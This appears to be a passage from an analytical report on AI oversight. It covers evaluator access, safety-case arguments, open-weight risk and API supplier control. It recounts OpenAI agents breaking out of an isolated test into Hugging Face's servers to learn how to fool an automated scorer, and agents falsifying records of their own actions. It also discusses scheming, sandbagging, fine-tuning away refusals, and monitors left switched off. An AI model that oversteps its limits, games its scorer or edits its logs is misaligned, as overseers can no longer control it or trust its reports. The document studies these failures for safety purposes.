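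AI companies began to promise such access in September 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, committed his company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describe the terms. Anthropic modelled the arrangement on bank supervision, in which regulators post resident examiners inside the largest banks, although no regulator sent METR. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the research lab Transluce.

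The table compares the two schemes with the investigation at OpenAI that summer, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

| Arrangement | What assessors get | What they do not get | Who controls publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Six days on site; over 1,000 unredacted transcripts | A remit to examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs | The investigators, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Wijk and colleagues |
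| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six staff with company computers, offices and internal tools | Customer data, legally privileged material, details of model architecture | METR, but Anthropic can redact narrow categories fixed in advance | CNA; Infobae |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Anything OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons; free choice of staff to interview | Apollo, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information | Mowshowitz; Mother Jones |

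Anthropic's terms are the more generous of the two current schemes. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, and Anthropic's staff may talk to it as they would to a colleague. Anthropic gives other evaluators more limited terms. The biosecurity group SecureBio does narrower reviews and needs the company's approval before it publishes.

Critics of OpenAI's scheme focus on the interviews. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation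 exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. Both points are fair, but neither explains why the company offered less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier.

These limits can leave an assessor with good grounds for criticising a system but poor grounds for approving it. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's own safety claims. Apollo will test four such claims at OpenAI, including the claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted to subvert the company during internal use. A single record of an attempt would refute that claim. To confirm it, Apollo would have to know that it had seen all the relevant records, and OpenAI may withhold some.

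### Whether control is enough

In July 2026 OpenAI had almost every power over an AI system. It had trained the models, ran them on its own research infrastructure, chose the test and was the only user. The models were working as agents, which take actions on a computer towards a goal, on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from each other, but some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

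Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face could not stop the agents at their source and did not know whose they were.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

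OpenAI held most of the five powers throughout. It had set the configuration, deliberately leaving out safeguards that it uses in its public products so that it could measure what the models could do. It could stop the runs, and began doing so on 19 July after an alert led it to the agents' activity. Its limits on the agents failed, although it had tested and validated the isolated environment beforehand. The biggest gap was in observation. OpenAI had monitors that read the reasoning its models write out as they work, but it had not switched them on for these tests, in which some of the agents wrote that the attack was unauthorised.

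OpenAI also had information that it failed to use. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The company opened a security incident on 5 July and resumed the tests after some repairs. The people who led that response did not know about the messages or did not see what they meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert. In Ashby's terms, OpenAI could act on the process but had a wrong model of it, because its managers believed that the agents were isolated.

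OpenAI locked away the weights of the internal model mainly responsible, paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

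These changes fit the causes that OpenAI identified, but outsiders have checked little of that account. OpenAI said that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It had already used what it learned from the investigation to make those monitors better at spotting this sort of behaviour, so the estimate may overstate how well they would have worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excluded the missed signs in May. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and warned that these agents have much worse judgement than human researchers.

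They also found that agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, a problem that better coverage would not solve by itself. Each case was small and aimed at deceiving the scorer, not people. But a company that relies on logs to observe its system needs to know that the system cannot edit them.

Reports of mistakes at more than one company strengthen the evidence. Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models got into outside organisations' real systems during security tests. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

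Aviation has a longer record, which also shows powerful companies failing because of what they did not consider. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident involving a modern aircraft came from software that failed to match its specification. They trace the failures to the requirements, which set out what the system had to do and depended on which hazards the engineers thought of. They cite the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS flight-control software could push the nose down. Boeing had control over the design and could have changed it, but its engineers had not dealt properly with the likelihood and danger of a fault in a single sensor.

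## Safety claims that do not depend on control after release

If a model could not cause a given harm whatever anyone did to it, nobody would need to watch it, restrict it or be ready to switch it off to prevent that harm. Its developer could publish the weights and the safety claim would still hold. But most safety claims about advanced models assume that a company keeps taking precautions after release, and which precautions are needed depends on the argument behind the claim.

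### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts these arguments into four kinds, illustrated by possible reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond: he is an infant (inability), he is in jail (control), he does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service assures us that the diamond is safe (deference). "Control" here means only restraints like the jail, which is much narrower than the five powers, so "safeguard argument" is a clearer name for this kind.

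| Argument | Claim about the model | What must stay true after release |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It could not cause the harm even with no restrictions | Nobody's later changes give it the missing ability |
| Safeguard | It might cause the harm, but monitoring, filters or isolation prevent it | The weights stay secure and somebody keeps the safeguards running |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended | It goes on behaving that way in new situations and after later changes |
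| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges it safe | The adviser stays trustworthy |

To make an inability argument, a red team first lists the ways that people using the model, or the model itself, could cause the harm if the model had no restrictions. Testing the plans would be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks that test the abilities a plan requires. For a plan in which a model earns money and copies itself across the internet, the proxy task might be to open an account on an online marketplace for odd jobs. The developer then trains the model to do these tasks. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it could not carry out the plans either.

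A model's failure on a test is weaker evidence than its success would be, because the training examples may have been too few, or a more advanced model might hide what it can do. Attackers may also think of plans that the red team missed, or build better software around the model. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer can keep measuring the model and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous. The developer can also show at the start that the model falls far short of being dangerous, for example by testing it on easier versions of the tasks. Withdrawal works only while the weights are secure, so a developer that publishes them has to rely on that safety margin.

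Buhl and colleagues build such a margin into their sketch of a safety case. It allows for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software, and for further training with over a tenth of the computing used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Once either allowance runs out, the developer must write a new safety case. If the new case failed, the developer could add safeguards to a hosted model or withdraw it, but could do neither for copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

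Clymer and colleagues also show how the kinds of argument combine. Anthropic had committed itself to securing a model's weights if the model could survive and replicate on the internet. Their reasoning for such a rule is roughly:

the model is likely safe if (it cannot replicate on its own) OR (its weights are secure AND its actions on the server are well monitored)

The part before the OR stays true without any work after release, as long as the model's abilities do not grow. The part after the OR depends on two ongoing tasks, and the argument fails if either stops. If a thief copied the weights, the developer would be in much the same position as if it had published them.

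In a trustworthiness argument, the developer tests the model in many circumstances and argues that it will keep behaving the same way. But users may collectively try harder than the testers did to provoke bad behaviour, and a rare input that never came up in testing may trigger it. Good behaviour also comes partly from training, and further training can remove it, so the argument requires someone who can keep the model's configuration unchanged. A deference argument has the same weaknesses because it relies on the AI adviser being trustworthy.

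Inability arguments suit harms that take skill, such as building a weapon or hiding sabotage. They are of little use for the discharge tool, because no developer could claim that its model is unable to omit a drug.

### DeepMind's scheming case

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in 2025, is an inability argument about scheming. It has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled people and at least basic situational awareness, which roughly means knowing what it is and what setting it is running in.
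2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on proxy tasks for stealth and for situational awareness, so it lacked at least one of them.

Either gap would be enough. DeepMind had to show only that the model could not have successfully pursued hidden goals, which is much easier than showing that it had none.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* presents the findings of six reviewers who worked on the case for about a day a week over three months. They praise DeepMind for setting out its argument explicitly, naming some of its weaknesses and publishing its tests. They think the tests give moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support to the broader claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. DeepMind had tested the model largely in isolation, whereas a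 deployed system may also have tools, a memory and instructions that tell it about its surroundings. DeepMind also had no proof that the model was not deliberately underperforming.

The first step also had problems. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same. The reviewers responded with two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

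The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Both events were mistakes, while DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate deception. Still, the CrowdStrike incident shows that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage, which makes it harder to believe that only an extremely stealthy system could do the same on purpose.

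DeepMind expected the safety case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months. The reviewers wanted to know what observation would end its validity sooner, because some of the abilities that would help a model scheme, such as planning and understanding what other people know, also make an assistant more useful, and developers are working to improve them. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they held it to the stricter standard that a deployment decision would require. That may be harsh for a research paper, but DeepMind cited the case in the model's official documentation.

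The reviewers questioned early on whether DeepMind's case was an inability argument, since so much of it concerned human oversight. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) returned to this question in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, when they tried to reuse the case for an invented robotics company. They concluded that it could be called a control case, meaning a safeguard argument. They wrote that "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment" that makes the claim hold.

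A model trying to sabotage a company's code would need great stealth if two engineers read every change it made, but a clumsy attempt could succeed if nobody read them. Knowing that a model lacks top human-level stealth is therefore reassuring only where the oversight is about as good as DeepMind assumed. By contrast, Clymer and colleagues' infant could not steal the diamond in any setting.

The case was only partly a safeguard argument. Its claim about situational awareness seems to depend less on oversight, because a model with no idea of its circumstances could hardly scheme at a customer's site either. If well supported, that claim would be enough for DeepMind's conclusion. But the evidence for it was weak, and the model might learn a good deal about where it was from a customer's instructions and files. Barrett led the earlier review and Bloomfield took part in it, so their later finding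 develops their own criticism and does not independently confirm it.

### Open weights as a test

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest test of whether a safety claim can hold without control, because the developer has none of the five powers over the copies that others download. Anyone with a copy can also remove the safeguards, so the developer has to assess what a determined attacker could turn the released model into.

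Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous they could become if an attacker modified them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained the larger of the two models to stop refusing harmful requests, then gave it extra training in biology and in hacking, with tools such as a web browser.

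The refusals disappeared almost completely, while the model kept its general abilities. On one biology test with long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the modified one beat the human expert baseline. The released model's refusals therefore could not show that gpt-oss was safe against such an attacker, so OpenAI had to base its safety argument on what the modified model could do.

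The researchers compared it with o3, a more capable OpenAI model whose weights were not public. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding which abilities are dangerous. In biology, a model rated High can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The researchers also compared the biology results with those of open-weight models from other companies, including DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

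| Modified gpt-oss against | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Ahead by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and behind on the rest; about level on tests run with SecureBio | Behind on every test |
| Other open-weight models | Generally the strongest, often by little; about 3–5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing on the SecureBio tests | Not compared |

The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Without hints, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of the simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues concluded that release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public but would not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI cited these findings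 among its reasons for releasing the model.

The study's weaknesses bias its results in both directions. The researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same harmful training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. Their training sets were fairly small and their surrounding software was simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. Most of the tests also used harmless tasks as proxies for dangerous ones. OpenAI was assessing its own product shortly before releasing it and compared it with o3, which it had also rated itself, although SecureBio helped run some of the tests.

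Filtering the training data is one possible safeguard that stays with a model after its weights are released. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out harmful material and roughly halved several collections of biological text. To test whether this helped, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biological data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but it did not. The comparison is loose because the models differ in other ways, and halving a collection is much milder than deleting it. Still, the result does not support the idea that a modest cut in the data makes a model safe to release.

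Feakins and colleagues call for early safety work, which could include changing the training to limit dangerous knowledge. This work matters most for open-weight models, because developers control those models only before release. Wallace and colleagues also call for methods that would stop users from tuning a released model towards certain tasks, an idea that several research groups have explored since 2023. Wallace and colleagues' own results show that ordinary refusal training is far from achieving this. Barrett and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that they knew of no safety case arguing that a model is safe however it is deployed because it is aligned.

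### Safety relative to models already available

A developer may argue that it does not need to show that its model is safe in absolute terms, because one more model makes little difference to attackers who can already download an equally capable one. Wallace and colleagues gave this reasoning more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a company can do so little after releasing the weights. Buhl and colleagues note that safety cases for self-driving cars also rely on comparison, commonly aiming to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

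Wallace and colleagues themselves raise the objection that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose that each new open-weight model scores three points higher on a test of dangerous knowledge than the best one before it. Every developer could truthfully say that its release added little, yet after ten releases the best public model would score 30 points higher than the one before the first release. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well as added risk.

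Comparing an open-weight model with a hosted one such as o3 shows whether the new model is more capable, but it doesn't account for the host's option to restrict or withdraw a hosted model if people start to misuse it. Even if gpt-oss and o3 had identical scores, OpenAI would no longer have that option with gpt-oss after releasing its weights.

A comparison with other open-weight models avoids this problem and is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to publish. It is much less useful as a safety claim, because the public learns only that the release adds a little risk, which could be true of a dangerous model.

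### What happens as models become more capable

In 2024 Clymer and colleagues thought inability arguments could be strong for the models of the time but would be the first to fail. They argued that a system able to do half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous abilities. They expected developers to move on to arguments based on safeguards and then on trustworthiness. Buhl and colleagues made a similar prediction and warned that the later arguments still lacked well-established methods.

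Developers have since started to move away from claiming that their models are incapable of harm. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, a level above High that none of its models had reached before. In June, Anthropic had said that Mythos 5, with its safeguards removed, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although the company judged the model to be below its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A developer cannot easily claim that a model is incapable of harm when its own assessment puts the model at or near the level where serious harm becomes possible.

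Barrett and colleagues think that inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable systems. They point to the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents displayed when they broke into Hugging Face. The break-in came only about 14 months after DeepMind published its inability case, which suggests that such claims may not hold for long. It does not refute DeepMind's case, which concerned a different company's model and claimed to hold only for the near future.

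The safety claim for a model such as Astra depends on safeguards that the host must maintain. For example, the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, which protects people while OpenAI runs the model and keeps the weights secure. If the weights became public, an attacker could try to train the refusals away, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. The host must also operate its safeguards consistently, which OpenAI failed to do when it left its monitors off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

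Safeguards may also stop being enough as models become more capable. To show that a model cannot get round its safeguards, the developer has a red team try to do so and assumes that the model could do no better. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that, for models that might manipulate people, this assumption becomes hard to justify once the model's abilities are comparable to those of human experts. The developer would then have to show that the model can be trusted, and behavioural tests may not show this if models act differently when they recognise a test.

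The small firm could avoid relying on a host's safeguards by building its discharge tool on a weaker open-weight model, for which an inability claim is still believable. That model would not need safeguards against people seeking help with weapons. But it might leave more medicines out of its summaries, which could be the greater danger for the hospital.

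## What a company loses when it reaches a model through an API

If the firm behind the discharge tool wants a stronger model than it can download, it will have to send the hospital's notes through an API to the servers of another company, the supplier, which may have trained the model or may only host it. The firm can still rewrite its own prompt, restrict the tool to two wards, store every request and answer, and switch the tool off. But it loses much of its control over what happens on the supplier's side.

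| What can happen | Power the firm loses | What the firm can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes without notice | Fixing the configuration | Test the drafts and stop using the model |
| The supplier adds filters or hidden instructions | Fixing the configuration; observing and changing part of its own product | Rewrite its own prompt and code |
| The supplier retires the version | Fixing the configuration | Move to another model |
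| The supplier cuts off access | Every power over the model, including sole say over when it stops | Fall back on doctors' own writing |
| Logs and causes stay with the supplier | Observing, and with it the knowledge needed to make repairs | Keep its own record of what it sent and received |

The supplier's terms also restrict what customers may do with the model, so the firm shares the power to limit use.

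### The same name, a different model

An API customer requests a model by name. The name may be an alias, which the supplier can point to a newer model at any time, or it may identify a snapshot, a version meant to stay unchanged. Over 19 months, DeepSeek moved its alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes this case and examines what nine model providers disclose about changes after release. All nine offer versioned names, but only five explain in their product documentation how to keep using a particular snapshot, and only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

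Eight of the nine providers publish release notes. The notes cover launches and prices well, but at most four providers document changes in the behaviour of models that customers already use. One person scored the providers, and a co-author checked the evidence. Because the scores are based on public information, they show how much companies disclose, not how often their models change.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known attempt to measure changes in models served through an API, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, with instructions to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. By June, GPT-4 had stopped showing its reasoning, and its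 average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to about four.

The first version of the study used only prime numbers. A newsletter article, AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that this could not distinguish skill from a habit of giving the same answer. It reported a test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, in which the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite". The article concluded that OpenAI's later training had changed the model's behaviour (what it does with a given prompt), but found no evidence that the model had lost capability (what it could do with a suitable prompt).

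Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the 84.0% comes from this mixed set. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 50% on it, so the March version did better than the critics suggested. The two tests probably gave different results because the critics left out numbers with a factor below 30, while the revised study included easy cases such as 16,450, which is even. James Zou, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

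The distinction between behaviour and capability matters less to a company with a product to run. AI as Normal Technology accepts that software built on an API can break when behaviour changes, even if a new prompt would restore the old result. The June GPT-4, for instance, tended to put extra text around the code it wrote, so the code no longer ran as delivered. If the discharge model began adding a friendly opening sentence to its drafts, the firm's software might fail to find the list of medicines. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had become worse but thought the lack of release notes might be more important, because nobody could build dependable software on a platform that changed without explanation.

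Chen and colleagues compared versions that OpenAI had labelled with different dates, so their study could not show whether a model changes while its name stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Every hour they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each an address at which one supplier serves one model. They asked for a single token (a word or part of one) in reply, along with its log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each possible token. These numbers vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers compared the average over 24 requests with the average over the next 24. They flagged a change only when the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

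Of the 189 endpoints, 29 showed suspected changes, 37 in total, although each endpoint was followed for less than three months on average. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a suspected change. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, many run by hosting companies such as Nebius and Fireworks. A firm that picks an open-weight model but pays someone else to run it may therefore get little stability from the published weights.

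No supplier has confirmed any of these changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said that it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method can detect a change, but it cannot distinguish new hardware from a retrained model or show whether the answers got worse. It also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned them. Where it works, it would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that analyse the model's answers.

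Harmful updates can get past a supplier's own tests too. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and made it more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' "thumbs up" ratings.

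ChatGPT used a custom version of GPT-4o that had received five major updates since its launch, according to Willison (2025), so the episode doesn't show that anything changed for businesses using dated snapshots through the API. But only OpenAI could restore the old version. A firm whose product ran on the updated model could have switched the product off, tried to correct the tone with its own prompt, or waited.

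### Filters and hidden instructions

The supplier may add its own instructions to the firm's request, screen the text with a filter, or route the request to a different model. Any of these can change the draft while the model's weights stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall found no supplier that reveals in its API responses which route a request took, and they could not inspect suppliers' hidden prompts.

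The same model can behave differently on different hosts in several ways. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies a content filter by default to GPT-5 models, which OpenAI serves through its own API without that filter. Suppose the firm tests the discharge tool through OpenAI, and the hospital then runs it on Azure. A filter meant to catch discussion of self-harm might block the notes of a patient admitted after an overdose, and the firm's tests would have missed this failure.

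Hidden instructions can change just as suddenly. Chauvin and colleagues count three times in 2025 when a modified system prompt reached people using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on the social network X. The company blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. These changes were in xAI's own product, but API customers run the same kind of risk if their supplier adds instructions to each request.

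When a draft comes back with a paragraph missing, the firm can check its records to rule out its own code as the cause. But it needs the supplier's help to tell whether the model left the paragraph out or a filter removed it.

### Retirement and cut-off

A supplier can retire a model version without breaking any promise it made about that version. AI as Normal Technology noted that in 2023 OpenAI kept old snapshots for only a few months. Retirement dates can also differ between suppliers of the same model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Cohere withdrew one of its Command R models in September 2025, but Bedrock served it until August 2026.

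*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) observes that moving an application to another model can be expensive because developers build applications around the quirks of a particular model. The small firm would have to rewrite its prompt and repeat its tests. If the tool counts as regulated software, the move could bring further duties. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that a large enough shift in behaviour may require a new assessment, or even a notice to the regulator, even if the product's own code hasn't changed.

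Suppliers usually announce a date for retiring a model, but they can cut off a customer's access overnight. In July 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its API under a clause that restricts competing uses. According to news reports, Anthropic's concerns included OpenAI's performance tests of Claude. OpenAI had its own models and could manage without Claude, but a small firm whose only product runs on one supplier's model could lose its business.

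The danger of a supplier cutting off access to its model depends on the product that uses it. If a tool that drafts discharge summaries stops working, doctors can write them by hand, which takes longer. But patients could die if a tool that monitors vital signs stops working overnight on a ward that has reduced its night staff because of it. The firm's safety case for such a tool would have to treat the supplier's power to stop the model as a separate hazard.

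Restrictions on benchmarking can also limit what people learn about a model. Six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied either forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses in words broad enough to cover it. These clauses probably would not stop the firm from testing its own product, but they might deter an outside assessor from comparing several models for the hospital.

### Logs, causes and the accountability horizon

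After a draft leaves out a blood thinner, the firm can look up the notes it sent and the draft it got back. The supplier has the rest of the record, such as which version ran, whether a filter acted and what its engineers changed the night before. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes testing whether managers can show, within one business day of a significant incident or supplier change, what changed, whom it affected and which controls worked or failed. If they can't, he thinks the product is not ready to launch. He offers no data for the one-day limit, but a hospital could easily write the test into its contract.

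Hopkins and colleagues distinguish "recourse", which halts a harm, from "repair", which corrects it. The firm has recourse because it can switch the tool off. It may be able to repair the fault with a new prompt, but if the supplier's update caused the fault, the firm would be guessing at a fix.

Asking the supplier does not always help, because the supplier has suppliers too. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, 2023) introduced the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see who does what. A firm that uses a model may never learn who labelled the developer's training data, and the developer may not know that a surgical ward depends on its model coping with 50 pages of notes. A developer that wanted to warn everyone affected by an update would not know whom to contact.

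Supply-chain links that a firm cannot see can undermine precautions that look sensible. A firm might buy drafting from one company and error-checking from another so that the two do not share the same faults. But if the second company built its checker on the first company's model, that model is checking its own work. *AI Supply Chains* calls these unseen connections hidden interactions.

Harm can also build up when each component does roughly what its maker intended. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* gives the invented example of a mental-health chatbot for a company's employees. A worker makes a passing complaint about feeling overwhelmed. The system looks up his recent messages, which mention deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies him as being in crisis. That result triggers an intervention plan, a second model writes a therapeutic reply,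 and the system files a formal report. Testing only the classifier or only the second model would probably miss the problem, and testing only the whole chatbot might reveal it without showing its cause. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often such cascades occur.

*AI Supply Chains* does have experiments, on what happens to information as companies pass it along. It uses the example of a hiring tool that depends on outside services to process applicants' documents. An employer has to explain why the tool rejected someone but cannot look inside the services. So each company approximates how its own model works, estimating how much each input pushes the result up or down, and passes the estimate on. The next company combines it with an estimate for its own model. For *d* models in a line, the expected error in the final explanation has a limit:

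final error ≤ K^(d−1) × E + L × (1 + K + … + K^(d−2))

Here E is the error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream, and K and L are constants that depend on the models and on how noisy each company's estimates are. If K is 2 and there are four models, the limit on the error is 8E + 7L. The limit grows exponentially with the number of models in the chain only if K is greater than one.

The researchers then simulated networks of small models with made-up applicant data. As the networks grew longer and wider, the passed-along explanation drifted further from the one a company with access to every model would have computed. Rejected applicants who followed the passed-along explanation would have had to change more about themselves to get a different result.

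Small models and invented data cannot show how much information a real supply chain loses, and a discharge summary has no explanation of this kind. But the same cause of loss may well affect warnings about a model's weaknesses. The host might summarise the developer's warning, and the firm might then summarise that summary for the hospital, which cannot check it against the model.

### What a retest can show

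Suppose the firm is worried that drafts will, in rare cases, contain an invented diagnosis. Before launch, clinicians check drafts for 3,000 past patients and find none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 clean drafts in a row is (1 − p)^3000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. Statisticians estimate this limit with the rule of three, which divides three by the number of tests when none has failed.

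The bound assumes that the test patients resemble future ones and that the model stays the same, so it no longer holds after an unannounced update. The Groningen hospital has about a thousand discharges a week, so a rate of 0.1% would mean about one invented diagnosis a week, and 0.3% would mean about three.

Say the firm finds out about the update and retests the tool on 1,000 patients.

| True rate after the update | Chance of no failures | Chance of at least one | Chance of three or more |
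|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 63% | 8% |
| 0.3% | 5% | 95% | 58% |

The retest will almost certainly show at least one failure if the failure rate has tripled, but it will probably show one even if the rate is still 0.1%. Because a failure is only 1.5 times as likely in the first case, an alarm that went off at the first failure would be close to useless. A clean retest is more informative, since it is about seven times as likely if the rate is still 0.1% than if it has tripled. On its own, however, a clean retest supports an upper bound of 0.3%, which is three times the firm's previous bound.

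The firm would need about 4,000 patients to tell the two rates apart reliably. If it raised the alarm at eight or more failures, it would catch a tripled rate 91% of the time and raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. At five minutes per draft, the clinicians would spend more than 330 hours reading, longer than the original test took, and would have to repeat this for every update.

The firm also doesn't know the model's original failure rate, because 0.1% was only an upper limit. If the original rate was 0.01%, a retest of an unchanged model would show a failure less than 10% of the time, so a single failure would be a much stronger warning that the model had changed.

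Some changes are easier to catch. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of old requests and on a fresh set. It also proposes a simple measure of drift:

D = the probability that the old and new versions produce different types of outcome for the same request

Types of outcome include answering, refusing and passing the request to a person. If an update makes the tool refuse notes it used to summarise, D will rise, and software can detect the rise without a clinician. But a draft with an invented diagnosis still counts as an answer, so the failure the firm fears most would leave D at zero. *RADE* therefore pairs D with a separate score for whether the answers are correct.

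### What pinned versions and change notices fix

A pinned version is a snapshot that the firm keeps requesting until it chooses to switch. Pinning restores part of the firm's power to fix the configuration, because it can test the next version while doctors keep using the old one. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic "compatibility gates" that block an update until it passes the customer's tests. With an alias, the new model may already be writing drafts when the tests begin, so a gate can come too late.

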